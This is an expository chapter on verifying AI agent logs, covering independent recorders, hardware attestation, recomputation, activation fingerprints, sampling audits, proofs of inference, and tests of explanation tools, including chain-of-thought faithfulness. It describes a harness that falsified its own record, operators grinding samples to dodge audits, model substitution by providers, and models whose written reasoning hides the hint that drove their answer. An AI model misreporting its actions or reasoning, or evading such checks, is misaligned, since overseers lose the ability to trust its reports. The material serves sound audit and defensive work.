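A copy that the operator cannot access gives better protection, and the model provider may already have one. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the first set of GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 73% of the calls.

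The services that an agent calls could also keep a second record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a system of signed receipts. Suppose the bank rents its agent from a software company. When the agent requests a credit file, it presents a token containing the bank's public key. The credit bureau signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts the contents so that only the bank can read them, and publishes the result in a public transparency log. The bank later collects the receipts for its token and compares them with the software company's log. The software company does not have the bureau's signing key, so it cannot forge a receipt.

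Figuera assumes that at least one of the services is honest. If they all collude with the software company, the receipts will match its false log. A missing receipt may mean either that the agent didn't make the call or that the service didn't issue a receipt. Figuera concedes that services currently have no reason to issue them.

### If the second writer fails

A second recorder can also fail, and the operator has to decide in advance what the agent does when that happens. If the agent carries on, it "fails open" and its actions go unrecorded. If it stops, it "fails closed" and the service goes down whenever the recorder does.

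Shaw's gateway saves each decision to disk before it answers the agent, except in the test that lost seven decisions. If it cannot save a decision, it does not return one. Shaw ran the gateway 70 times with 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes, frozen programs and full storage, and every decision that reached the requesting program was in the log exactly once.

This design reduced availability. When Shaw added a delay of 50 milliseconds in each direction between the gateway and its database, only about 12% of the requests sent during the slowdown received a decision. Even without faults, the gateway running on a laptop could sustain a median of only 58.5 decisions a second for one customer. By default, the product fails open, which means it lets calls run without a decision, and it leaves a marker for each one.

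This kind of log also makes records harder to compare, because it lists permissions, some of which never led to an action. In Shaw's 70 runs, 287 logged decisions never reached the requesting program, and another 4,548 arrived after two seconds, by which time an agent that fails closed would have abandoned the call. An auditor who compared this log with the harness's record could wrongly conclude that the harness had left out thousands of actions.

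Keeping two recorders helps less if they share a server or a network and so tend to fail together. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* gives a formula for two checkers that each miss a fault with probability p:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always coincide. The formula also applies to recorders. If two recorders each lose 10% of events independently, 1% of events are missing from both. With a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 5.5%.

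Comparing two records cannot reveal an event that is missing from both, but it may be possible to estimate how many such events there are. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) does this with capture-recapture, a method best known for estimating wild animal populations. Suppose the gateway's log contains 80 of the agent's actions, and the bank's databases and outbox show traces of 60, of which 48 are also in the log. The traces therefore cover 48 of the 80 logged actions, or 60%. If they cover the same share of all actions, the agent took about 100 actions in total. The two sources together contain 92 different actions, so about 8 are missing from both.

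The estimate relies on the two sources missing actions independently. Theodoro tested it by repeatedly shutting down the programs that forwarded two activity logs. When the estimate also used the final state of the databases and outgoing messages, its 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. The two logs lost entries in the same outages, and when the estimate used them alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of faults in the test set-up. Counting all of them as failures would lower the success rate with the additional data from 97% to just under 90%.

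The estimate can be wrong without any visible sign. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before. Even from a good estimate, the auditor would learn only that about eight actions were missing, not whether anyone had approved them.

### Privacy and storage

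A gateway that records all of the agent's traffic also keeps a second copy of every applicant's credit file. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that rich logs can expose private records, passwords and employees' actions to developers and auditors who do not need to see them. It recommends limits on purpose, access and retention, and a way to extract only the minimum evidence needed for a dispute. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that a central store of agent records concentrates the power to observe people with whoever runs it.

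Zhao suggests that the second writer record only the fields needed to apply the decision rule. To check a policy on email attachments, for example, a gateway could record the sender, the recipient, the time and the attachment's hash, but not the email's text. The receipts in Figuera's system also contain hashes of the request and the reply. Hashes work less well for the comparisons Dai and colleagues made, because harnesses format the same text differently, which changes the hash.

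Storage and speed are smaller problems. In the first set of GPT-5.5 runs, the ledger needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, but it took up 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the recorder kept each version. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call.

To delete an applicant's messages, the bank has to erase them from both the harness's log and the ledger and note the erasure in each. If it erases them only from the log, it still holds her data, and the next comparison will show the messages as omitted.

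## How to verify which software and model produced a record

The harness's log and the gateway's ledger can match and still record the wrong model, because both copy the model's name from the same label. Suppose the bank's log records that version 4 of the scoring model put an applicant's risk of default at 31%. An auditor can check this in two ways. In attestation, the machine supplies evidence, before it handles any applications, that it is running version 4. In recomputation, the auditor runs version 4 on the logged application months later and checks whether it gives 31%.

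### How a machine attests to its software

Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software is running on a machine. The signing key is kept in a security chip, or a protected part of the main processor, where the bank's administrators cannot read it. The hardware maker issues a certificate for that key.

The process starts when the machine does. Each piece of software computes the hash of the next piece before starting it and passes the hash to the chip, which updates a stored value, the measurement:

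m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(component))

The measured components include the operating system, the harness, its libraries and the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). As in a hash chain, a change to any component changes the final value. Software can extend the measurement but cannot set it to an arbitrary value.

The auditor then checks the machine in four steps:

1. She sends it a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
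2. The chip signs the measurement together with the nonce. The signed result is a quote.
3. She checks the signature against the maker's certificate and confirms that the quote contains her nonce.
4. She compares the measurement with the published value for the software the bank claims to use.

Without the nonce, the bank could save a quote in March, replace the harness in April and present the old quote in June.

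An attestation quote describes a machine, not a particular log entry. The harness can link the two by creating a fresh signing key in protected memory when it starts and having the chip include the matching public key in the quote. An entry with a valid signature under that key then came from the measured software.

An auditor who arrives in November cannot obtain a quote for what a machine was running in June, so the bank has to collect quotes while the machine is running. A nonce supplied by a witness shows that the quote was made after the nonce, and storing the quote in the bank's countersigned log shows that it was made before the log's next root.

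Attestation does not slow a model much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a language model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor, with and without its protected mode. The protected mode reduced output by 15% when the machine handled one request at a time, but by only 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy provider works.

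Although a quote identifies a program, it does not show that the program is reliable. Otsuka and colleagues likewise note that the certificates companies issue to running programs after checking their properties give no assurance about what the programs will do next. The altered version of aider from the previous section, which falsified its own record, would have produced a measurement that matched no published release. But SWE-agent's measurement would have been correct even though it dropped tool calls, because it was running exactly as its developers wrote it.

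The auditor also has to trust the hardware maker. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that attestation depends on the maker's keys and firmware and on chips that do not leak secrets, and that it ties the provider to particular processors. Researchers have broken attestation on current hardware, so a valid quote is strong but not conclusive evidence.

### What a published measurement stands for

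A matching measurement is useful only if someone knows what the software with that hash does. Developers have three ways to connect a hash to something people can examine.

Signing is the most common verification method. The developer hashes every file in a release, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. For a model, the files include the weights, which may take up hundreds of gigabytes. A bank that uses the model can then check that its copy is the one the developer released, although the signature doesn't show what is in the release.

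A reproducible build connects the hash to source code. Two people who compile the same code usually get slightly different files, because the compiler inserts details such as the time and the folder name. If the developer removes these differences, anyone can compile the published code and check that the result has the same hash as the release. This doesn't work as well for models, because repeating the training of a large model costs too much and would probably give different weights anyway. A signature on a model shows who released it, but outsiders can rarely confirm what went into it.

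Public release logs address the risk that a developer makes a special version for one customer. The developer enters the hash of every release in a Merkle log, and customers refuse any software whose hash is not in it. The developer can still release a harmful version, but everyone can see that it exists.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, combines attestation with a public append-only log. Apple records the measurement of every production release in the log and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. Before sending a request, the user's device automatically checks the servers' attestation and encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it.

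Apple has published the source code of only some security-critical parts, so researchers have to study much of the system in compiled form. Apple also designs the chips that sign the attestations, so the attestations give a user who distrusts Apple less assurance than they would if the hardware and software came from different companies. The system deletes requests after answering them, so it is an example of how to establish which software handled a request, but not of how to keep a record of the answer.

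### Libraries that write logs and compute explanations

A harness usually contains much more code from outside libraries than code its developers wrote. One library may format the log entries, another may send them to storage, and a third may compute the explanations. An attacker who alters the formatting library can make it drop an entry before the harness hashes it, and one who alters the explanation library can make it report debt instead of postcode as the main reason for a refusal. In either case, the hash chain and the witnesses then protect the false record.

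Such libraries have failed before. In December 2021, security researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java library for writing logs, that let outsiders run their own code on the machines that used it. In March 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor that a maintainer had planted in XZ Utils, a compression library found on most Linux systems. The maintainer had signed the releases, so the signatures were valid. Part of the malicious code was in the release files but not in the public source repository, so anyone who had built the library from the repository and compared the result with the release would have found a difference.

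The bank can pin the exact hash of every library its harness may load and include all of these hashes in the measurement. If a developer then announces in August that a logging library has been compromised since May, the bank can use its stored quotes to find out which machines ran the compromised version and which entries they wrote. Pinning would not have stopped the XZ backdoor, because the bank would have pinned the hash of the bad release.

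Zhang assumes that PunkGo, the program that records agents' actions on a personal computer, is genuine and correct. Everything in the log depends on this assumption because PunkGo does not yet have attestation. Zhang proposes to address this in future work by running PunkGo in a protected part of the processor with remote attestation.

### Why a rerun can give a different answer

Recomputation needs no special hardware at the bank. The bank commits to its model in advance by publishing a hash of the weights. When the auditor receives the weights, she checks them against the hash, runs the model on the logged application and compares the result with the logged score. If the logged score is 31%, a small scoring model should give 31% again, apart from rounding in the last digits. If it gives 21%, the input, output or model version in the log is wrong.

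Language models are harder to check because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps only four significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the sum to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. A language model performs billions of operations for every token (a word or part of a word), and the order of the additions depends on the type of processor, the software version and how many requests the server is handling together.

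Most of these differences are harmless. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and all the text after it may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model gave 80 different replies to the same prompt, sent 1,000 times, although the software was set to choose the most likely token every time. Using the same setting, Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, and the replies never matched exactly.

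*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that these differences are mostly predictable, so exact checks may still be possible. Reruns of several models matched to the last bit when they used the same type of processor, software versions, number format for the weights, division of work among processors, and number of requests processed together. The content of the other requests made no difference. The exception was some software for models with compressed weights, which adds the parts of a sum in an unpredictable order.

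Four of the five conditions rarely change while a service is running. Recording the fifth, the number of simultaneous requests, adds one whole number to the log for each step of the model. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia processors on an ordinary computer, so the auditor might not need the same hardware. But the bank has to record all five conditions when the agent runs, and a commercial provider might not disclose them.

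A provider can also prevent the differences. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that generates text at normal speed, checks it with a method that always gives the same result, and corrects any mismatch. The server checks and corrects only the requests that need it, and the paper lists auditing as one such use. The bank could request this check for loan decisions but not for marketing texts.

### Tolerance tests and fingerprints

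If an exact match isn't possible, the auditor has to decide how large a difference to accept, and a wide tolerance leaves room for cheating. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that with bfloat16, a compact number format that many models use, recomputation errors were too large for meaningful guarantees and could hide an attacker's changes.

One response is to compare values that rounding hardly affects. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. Because large activations are more stable than small ones, the provider takes the 128 largest from the last layer every 32 tokens and stores their positions and values in compressed form. Each fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, about a thousandth of what the full activations would need.

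To check an entry, the auditor feeds the prompt and the logged reply through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating the reply again. She counts how many of the 128 values have a different exponent, the part of a number that gives its rough size, and rejects the entry if more than 38 do. She also checks that the remaining digits are close enough.

| Difference between the original run and the check | Mismatched exponents out of 128 |
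|---|---|
| Type or number of processors | At most 20 |
| Software for one part of the model | At most 28 |
| A hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| A hidden instruction to avoid certain topics | At least 74 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

The test made no errors, but Ong and colleagues chose the threshold after looking at the error statistics. The tests of different processors used 400 prompts on each of three models, and with 1,200 runs, a true error rate of 0.25% would still have had a 5% chance of producing no errors. They also found that the margin was small when the provider had switched to an 8-bit number format, which is one of the likelier ways to save money.

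Karvonen and colleagues point out that an activation fingerprint shows that the model would compute these activations when reading the text, but not that the model wrote it. Their own test, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of each token. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, using numbers that the software derives from a starting value called the seed. If the log includes the seed, the auditor can work out which token the model should have chosen at each position. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched. When one doesn't match, the auditor measures how close the logged token came to being chosen. A near miss is probably due to rounding, while many large gaps suggest a different model or setting.

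They tested this on three models with about a million tokens for each configuration. About 300 tokens were enough to tell almost perfectly whether a provider had compressed the weights to 4 bits. Detecting 8-bit compression of only the model's working memory was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the honest runs came from several types of processor, the simplest version of the test could not reliably detect the smallest changes in one of the models. They also tested their own activation fingerprint, which detected 4-bit compression from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

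A 300-token loan refusal is therefore long enough to reveal that a heavily compressed model wrote it. To detect a subtler change, the auditor would have to combine many refusals. She could then tell that something was wrong with June's decisions as a whole, but she could not identify any affected applicant.

### How many entries to check

The auditor doesn't have to rerun every entry. If a fraction f of the entries is false and she checks m entries at random, the chance that she finds at least one false entry is

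P = 1 − (1 − f)^m

If a fraction f of the entries are false, the probability that a check of one random entry finds no false entry is 1 − f, and the probability that m independent checks find none is (1 − f)^m. If 1% of the entries are false, 300 checks find at least one with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Share of false entries | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
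| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the proportion of false entries is the same, 300 checks are about as likely to find one in a log of ten million entries as in a log of 100,000. But sampling is a poor way to find a single false entry. If the bank falsified only one refusal out of 10,000, 300 checks would have a 3% chance of finding it. The affected applicant should ask the auditor to check her entry.

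The formula assumes that every check gives the right answer. If the test wrongly rejects 1% of true entries, then by the same calculation, 300 checks of a log with no false entries have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and would produce three on average. If 1% of the entries were false, there would be about six alarms, but a log with no false entries would also produce six or more about 8% of the time. The auditor therefore needs a test with a much lower error rate, or a stricter second test for entries that fail the first.

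The operator must fix the log before learning which entries the auditor will check. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, examined this problem in a system that checks random parts of a model's calculation. If the system derives the sample from the sealed data alone, a dishonest operator can seal a false version, see which parts the auditor would check, and try again until the sample misses the false parts. With a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. In the bank's log, a sample of 300 entries misses all the falsified entries about one time in 20 when they make up 1% of the log, so the bank would need about 20 attempts on average. To prevent this, the auditor should draw the sample after witnesses have countersigned the log, using a random number that the bank could not predict.

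Checking 300 entries is cheap. If each contains 5,000 tokens, the auditor has to process 1.5 million tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of running modern language models at a few dollars per million. She also needs the model's weights, which are harder to get because providers of closed models do not release them.

### Checking a model without its weights

An auditor can compare a provider's service with one she trusts to run the same model. Cai and colleagues found that older tests of this kind were weak. Programs trained to recognise a model's style did no better than guessing at telling a compressed model from the original. A statistical comparison of replies worked for some large models, but it failed when the provider substituted the compressed version for only 20% of requests.

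*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for detecting when one model has been replaced by another. The researchers ask the service to choose from a short list, such as numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the frequencies of the answers form a fingerprint. The researchers sent each of five questions 50 times and compared the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. They tested 16 current models in all 240 combinations of advertised and substituted model. For the four models in their cost analysis, the verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

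The test can raise a false alarm if the provider has added its own instructions or changed a setting. A provider that recognises the questions could also pass by sending them to the genuine model. The auditor learns only how the service behaves at the time of the test. If the provider used a cheaper model in June and switched back in July, an audit in November would not reveal that the cheaper model produced the June entries.

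### Proofs of inference in 2026

A zero-knowledge proof could settle a June entry without revealing the weights, if the provider had already committed to its model.

Until recently, this was practical only for small models. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Ong and colleagues list 803 seconds as the time to check a proof, but *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter version took 388 seconds to prove and 2.4 seconds to check. Some systems are still slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 526 seconds for the largest of three versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with 16 tokens of text on an ordinary processor. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) projects its times at GPT-2 scale from smaller tests.

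The fastest systems of 2026 can handle much larger models.

| System | Model | What it proved | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One pass | 803 s | Yes |
| Lim and Yong | Llama 2, 70 billion | 5 of 163 parts of one run | 1,259 s | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens each | About 220 s | Yes |

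*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents the Sable proof system and also describes Anthropic's FlashProve. Both run on a single graphics processor. FlashProve's model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token, so its output is easier to prove than the model's size suggests. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the token that follows the text, and only if the model always picks the most likely token. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, including randomly chosen ones, but the file is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check. At public prices, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so an auditor's sample of 300 entries would cost about $19 to prove and take just over an hour and a half to check.

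Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that an observer could reconstruct secret weights from about 20,000 proofs, so the system is meant for models whose weights are already public.

Both systems avoid the rounding problem by proving a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model had the same likeliest token as the ordinary version only 86.3% of the time, so the bank can't run the ordinary model and later prove its log entries with the whole-number one. It has to use the whole-number version for its decisions too, and accept any loss of quality. On two standard tests, whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals.

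Song's system instead leaves the ordinary model unchanged, records its intermediate results and proves that a random sample of them falls within a permitted rounding error. The same sampling formula applies, so with the default settings a provider could do just under half of the work incorrectly on every reply and still pass. Lowering this limit to 10% would increase the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the proof would need about 6.6 times as much computation. So far, Song has completed the main proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which took 450 seconds.

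Lim and Yong also prove only a sample of the calculation. In their largest test, they proved five of the 163 parts, which were the beginning, the end and three of the other 161. If one of those 161 had been false, there was a 1.9% chance that it would have been among the three.

### What each method requires of the auditor

| Method | What the auditor needs | Whom or what she trusts | What can still go wrong |
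|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Quotes from the time of the event and the published measurements | The hardware maker and whoever examined the software | Genuine software with a fault |
| Recomputation | The weights, the logged input, the settings and the seed | Her own computer and the chosen tolerance | A change small enough to pass |
| Comparison with a trusted service | Access to both services | The operator of the trusted service | A provider that cheats only on other requests or at other times |
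| Proof of inference | The commitment, the log entry and the proof | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof | A whole-number model that differs from the one in use |

Recomputation is the obvious choice for the bank's scoring model, because the model is small and the bank can show it to an auditor in confidence. The language model that runs the agent probably belongs to another company, which won't release the weights, so the bank could ask for attestation now and for proofs when the provider can supply them.

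Unlike attestation, recomputation and proofs can begin after a dispute has started, provided the bank committed to the model and logged the details beforehand. But they show only that the calculation is correct, not which machine carried it out or when, as Song notes about proofs. If the bank's agent made up the 31% figure in June without running the scoring model, and the model happens to give 31%, the auditor will find nothing wrong. Attestation could reveal this, because it identifies the software that wrote the entry.

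With any of these methods, the auditor also has to know which model the hash refers to. Lim and Yong point out that a commitment fixes a set of weights, not a product name. If the bank commits to version 3 and calls it version 4, every rerun and proof will still succeed. The regulator that approved version 4 can prevent this by keeping its own copy of that version's hash.

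## How to test whether an explanation tool describes the model

After the auditor confirms that version 4 of the scoring model produced the 31%, she still has to judge the reason the bank gave for it. The stored explanation lists debt as the main reason. This explanation may be wrong even though witnesses have countersigned it and an unaltered tool generated it from the right model and application. Some explanation tools produce much the same output whatever the model does.

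Researchers test explanation tools indirectly, for example by damaging a model and checking whether its explanations change. They can't check an explanation against the true reason directly, because nobody has a list of such reasons for a model with millions of parameters.

### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

The best-known test comes from image recognition. A saliency map colours pixels according to how much they influenced the model's answer. The simplest maps show the gradient, which is how much the score for "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a model's trained weights with random numbers, working back from the output layer until the whole model was random. A random model can't recognise birds, so a map that stays the same throughout cannot show how the trained model recognised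 one.

When the model's weights were randomized, gradient maps changed, as did maps from GradCAM, a method that highlights broad regions of a picture. Maps from two other popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. People may have found these maps convincing because the outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the answer "bird".

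For some methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Integrated gradients adds up gradients between a blank picture and the real one. After the researchers randomised several layers, its map still showed the bird's outline, but it no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it.

The bank could run the same test by scrambling the scoring model's weights and using the tool to explain the same application again. If debt still came out as the main reason, perhaps because the debt figure is unusually large, the tool would be describing the application rather than the model.

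Later work showed that the result depends on the test's design. If a photograph contains only a bird, a good map of almost any model may highlight the bird. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result also depends on how the tester randomises the weights. It suggested that random weights may make gradients noisier, which would change a map for reasons unrelated to what the model had learned.

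Passing this test is only weak evidence that a tool describes the model. A tool that used the weights to seed a random number generator, then coloured the pixels from its output, would produce a new map whenever the weights changed. It would therefore pass even though its maps were meaningless.

### Readable features in an untrained language model

A sparse autoencoder splits a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature might respond to legal terms and another to DNA sequences. Because there are often tens of thousands of features, researchers use a second language model to label them. It reads passages in which a feature was active and writes a description of the feature. A model then uses that description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages. Accurate predictions give the feature a high interpretability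 score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomisation test to this procedure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights, then scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained originals. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where the researchers replaced every word with fresh noise.

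A random network still passes on some of the structure of its input. For example, it can have a feature that responds only to the word "loan", which is easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues found that features of the trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while those of the random models did not. The autoencoders had therefore picked up something the models learned in training, but the usual score did not reflect it. The researchers stress that they do not claim the autoencoders missed everything the models learned.

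In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues created artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, which would normally count as a good result, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The researchers then used real language models to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them.

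| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the loosest of these versions, each feature's direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. The small gaps are therefore better evidence against the measures than against the autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the standard test suite. At some settings, two of the suite's measures fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one.

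If a log entry records that a feature labelled "financial hardship" was active when the agent refused a loan, the auditor should ask for more than the feature's interpretability score. She could ask how features from a randomised copy of the model score, and whether the agent still refuses the loan when someone switches the feature off.

### Shapley values with two features

The bank's scoring model uses a few named inputs, so the bank can explain it with more exact methods. The most common is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Suppose the model has only two inputs, debts and job history. The bank runs the model on all four combinations, taking each input from either the applicant's data or an average applicant's data.

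| Inputs taken from the applicant | Risk of default |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Debts only | 28% |
| Job history only | 19% |
| Both | 31% |

The simple tool described earlier replaced one input at a time and attributed 12 points to debt and 3 to job history. These add up to 15 points, but the applicant's risk is 21 points above the average applicant's. The tool missed the other 6 points because the two inputs overlap, so setting either one to the average lowers the risk less while the other is still bad.

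SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the results. Debt adds 18 points if it comes first (from 10% to 28%) and 12 if it comes second (from 19% to 31%), so its SHAP value is 15. Job history adds 9 points or 3, so its value is 6. Together they make 21. For n inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs other than i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S take the applicant's values and the rest take values from the reference data, which here is a single average applicant. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, both fractions are ½.

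The number of sets doubles with each additional input. Twenty inputs give about a million sets, and 60 give more than 10¹⁸. Shortcuts exist for some kinds of model, such as decision trees, but for neural networks most people use estimators, which try only a sample of the sets. The best-known estimator is KernelSHAP.

An explanation tool's estimates can differ from run to run. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran the same estimator on the same model and case, and found that the top-ranked features changed substantially, including the first. A rejected applicant could be told on Monday that the main reason was debt and on Tuesday that it was her job history, though nobody had changed the model or her file.

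### Checking estimates against proven bounds

An auditor needs the exact SHAP value to measure an estimate's error. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSHAP, an algorithm that computes exact SHAP values for neural networks, or ranges that provably contain them, without trying every set of input features.

VeriSHAP uses methods from neural network verification that bound a network's output over a range of inputs. Suppose these methods show that debt adds between 10 and 20 points whichever set of the applicant's other features the model is given. The SHAP value of debt is an average of these contributions, so it must also lie between 10 and 20. VeriSHAP then splits the sets into those that include job history and those that don't, and bounds each group separately. If debt adds 11 to 13 points in one group and 17 to 19 in the other, and the groups have equal weight,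 its SHAP value lies between 14 and 16. With enough splits, the lower and upper bounds meet at the exact value, and for a linear model they meet without any splitting.

Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with the usual exact method, which tries every set. The table gives examples from their tests, which had a ten-minute limit.

| Number of sets | Trying every set | VeriSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰, about a million | Exact in 9 s | Exact in 20 s |
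| 2²⁵, about 34 million | Out of memory | Exact in 316 s |
| 2³⁰, about a billion | Out of memory | To within 1% of the output in 322 s |
| 2⁶⁰, about 10¹⁸ | Out of memory | To within 10% of the output in 13 s |

Even the widest of these ranges could settle some disputes. Ten percent of a 31% output is 3.1 points, so debt would lie between 11.9 and 18.1 points and job history between 2.9 and 9.1. The ranges do not overlap, so debt must rank higher.

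Whether VeriSHAP succeeds depends on more than the number of inputs. It failed to find tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 inputs. But it found exact values for an image divided into 64 squares in 34 seconds, because many sets of squares gave the same output. The networks in these tests were small, and VeriSHAP is far from being able to handle a language model.

The researchers also used the exact values to grade the estimators. LeverageSHAP, a newer method, was more accurate than KernelSHAP, while a third, TreeMSR, did well on some datasets and badly on others. A single estimate takes much less time than VeriSHAP but doesn't show how large its error is. To measure how much the estimates varied, the researchers repeated each one 100 times. On two of the three datasets in this comparison, that took longer than computing the exact values.

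Like the simple tool's result, an exact SHAP value depends on the reference data. Calculating it also involves running the model on invented applicants, some of whom could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

The language model that runs the bank's agent produces another kind of explanation. Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. A log that includes this text seems to contain the reason for every decision.

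In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's written reasoning needs separate evidence before anyone treats it as an explanation. They define reasoning as faithful if it includes every factor that was important to the answer and if changing a step would change the answer. They describe a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the model, one process retrieved the approximate sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60, alongside other steps that did the addition. When the study's researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

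Many researchers rely on models' written reasoning anyway. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on such reasoning, and in 217 of them a central claim depended on the text reflecting a model's computation. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers.

The usual test gives a model a reason to choose an answer, then checks whether its explanation mentions that reason. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without one of six kinds of hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so detail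 is not evidence that an explanation is complete. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates at first, but *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) notes that they soon levelled off.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Rates of acknowledging the hint ranged from 40% to 90%, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 75%, almost twice its earlier figure. This increase does not show that the model had improved, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was probably more lenient, and the provider may have updated the model. The choice of judge alone made a large difference. One language model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 70% of the 10,276 cases, while a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models did so in 83%.

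The models acknowledged 79% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 36% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

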